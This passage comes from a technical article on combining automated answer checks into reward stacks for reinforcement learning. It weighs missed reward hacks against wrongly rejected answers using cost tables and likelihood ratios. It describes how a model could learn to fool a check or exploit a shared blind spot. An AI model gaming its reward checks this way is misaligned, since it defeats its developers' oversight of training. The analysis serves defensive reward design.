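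The weaker judge also had lower precision, but each judge was grading a different model's answers by then. As the weaker judge's model got worse, fewer of its answers were right, which lowers precision even if the judge hasn't changed. Plesner and colleagues therefore caution that a fair comparison requires both judges to grade the same answers. A developer needs fresh answers from the current model to measure how well the stack works now, and a shared set of answers to decide which check is better.

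### Putting a price on each error

Once F and N are known, choosing a stack means deciding how much of one error to accept in exchange for less of the other. The average cost of a stack's errors per answer is

(share wrong) × F × (cost of a missed hack) + (share right) × N × (cost of a wrong rejection)

According to Fanshawe and colleagues, medical analysts choose test sequences in much the same way, but also include the price of the tests. The table applies the formula to the running example, assuming independent errors, and gives the weighted total of errors per 1,000 answers, with a wrong rejection counted as 1.

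| Stack | 20% right, hack costs 1 | 20% right, hack costs 10 | 80% right, hack costs 1 | 80% right, hack costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 170 | 1,610 | 80 | 440 |
| Two in series | 52 | 340 | 86 | 158 |
| Three in series | **35** | 93 | 116 | **130** |
| Four in series | 38 | **50** | 149 | 152 |
| Two of three | 85 | 833 | **27** | 214 |

When most answers are wrong, there are many hacks to catch and few right answers to wrongly penalize, so the strict stacks do best. If missed hacks count more than wrongly penalized answers, a fifth check would still lower the weighted error slightly, to 48, and a sixth would raise it to 53. When most answers are right and both errors count equally, a majority vote has a far lower weighted error than any series stack.

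The formula also shows that the total harm from errors is proportional to F + N, and therefore to 1 − J, only if a missed hack is p/(1 − p) times as bad as a wrong rejection, where p is the share of right answers. A developer who maximizes J assumes this ratio, which few would choose on purpose. It treats a missed hack as a quarter as bad as a wrong rejection when 20% of answers are right, and as four times as bad when 80% are.

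Strictness helps much less when the checks share a blind spot. If 5% of wrong answers fool every check, the lowest cost in the second column rises from 50 to about 440, and 400 of that comes from the blind spot. A check that caught half of the blind-spot answers and nothing else would cut the cost by 200. Wrongly rejecting another 5% of right answers would add back only about 8.

Choosing a weight for each kind of error is hard. Random errors of either kind mostly slow learning, which suggests similar weights for the two. But the experiments described earlier suggest that exploitable wrong acceptances do more harm than other errors. Wrong rejections can also be harmful if they affect every right answer to some kind of question. It therefore makes sense to divide errors into types and weight each type separately. The formula also takes F as fixed, so a developer who expects the model to learn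 a hack should use the F that would result, or increase the weight.

### Combining scores instead of verdicts

An AND or OR rule uses only whether each check accepted the answer, while a likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. The ratio is the probability that a right answer would produce the observed results, divided by the probability that a wrong answer would. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given F, no rule accepts more right answers than accepting those with the highest ratios.

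The costs determine how high the ratio must be. Rewarding an answer is worthwhile if its ratio exceeds

(share wrong × cost of a missed hack) / (share right × cost of a wrong rejection)

When all three example checks accept an answer, the ratio is 4.75³, or about 107. When only two accept it, the ratio is 1.4. The required ratios in the four columns of the cost table are 4, 40, 0.25 and 2.5, so all three checks must accept an answer in every column except the third, where two are enough. This is why the majority vote beats three checks in series in the third column and loses in the others.

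When equally good, independent checks give pass-or-fail verdicts, the best rule is always some k-of-n vote, but scores allow better rules. Suppose each check rates answers low, medium or high. Right answers get those ratings 5%, 35% and 60% of the time, and wrong answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. Accepting anything above low gives the same F of 0.20 and N of 0.05 as before. The table combines two such checks, assuming they err independently, 80% of answers are right, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

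| Rule | F | N | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at least medium | 0.040 | 0.098 | 86 |
| Either at least medium | 0.360 | 0.003 | 74 |
| First high, or second at least medium | 0.240 | 0.020 | 64 |
| Both at least medium, or one high | 0.120 | 0.038 | 54 |

The last rule follows the likelihood ratio. One high and one low rating give a ratio of 0.75, above the required 0.25, while one medium and one low give 0.15. No choice of thresholds lets a single AND or OR accept both a high with a low and two mediums while rejecting a medium with a low.

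The ratios can simply be multiplied only if the checks err independently. Otherwise, multiplying them counts the same evidence twice. Fanshawe and colleagues list logistic regression among the ways to learn a combined score from data, but regression generally needs every check's result for every case. Logs from a series stack don't include all those results, which is another reason to run every check on a random sample.

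The last rule in the table works best on today's answers, but it may be easier to exploit because a high rating from one check makes up for a low rating from the other. A model that learns to fool either check completely gets the reward every time, whereas in a series stack the other check could still block it. No way of combining scores can separate wrong answers from right ones if every check scores them the same.

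### Precision or J as the target?

Developers who don't want to weight missed hacks against wrongly penalized answers could aim for high precision or high J. In research on noisy rewards, an earlier version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues advised preferring moderate accuracy with high precision, while the formula from Rad and colleagues supports aiming for high J when errors are random.

Plesner and colleagues no longer give that advice. They say in their revised paper that the experiments can't establish a general preference for precision, for the reasons given earlier.

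The choice makes a large difference on hard questions. When 2% of answers are right, a majority vote of three example checks has the highest J in the running example, 0.889, but its precision is only 16%, meaning that 16% of its rewards go to right answers. Three checks in series have a J of 0.849 and a precision of 69%. In the formula from Rad and colleagues, learning speed depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the model would still learn faster from the series stack. A high J is therefore only a rough guide to fast learning, and precision is limited too because it ignores wrong rejections.

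Random errors may also do more than slow learning down. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models with planted errors and found that the accuracy gap remained when the researchers used much more computation. However, they did this by increasing the number of rollouts per question, which isn't the same as training for more steps.

Precision is more useful for monitoring a stack than for choosing one. F can rise even in healthy training, but precision measured on fresh, labeled answers falls only when hacks become more common relative to right answers among the answers the stack accepts. Moya and colleagues proved that this change can't be detected from the training record.
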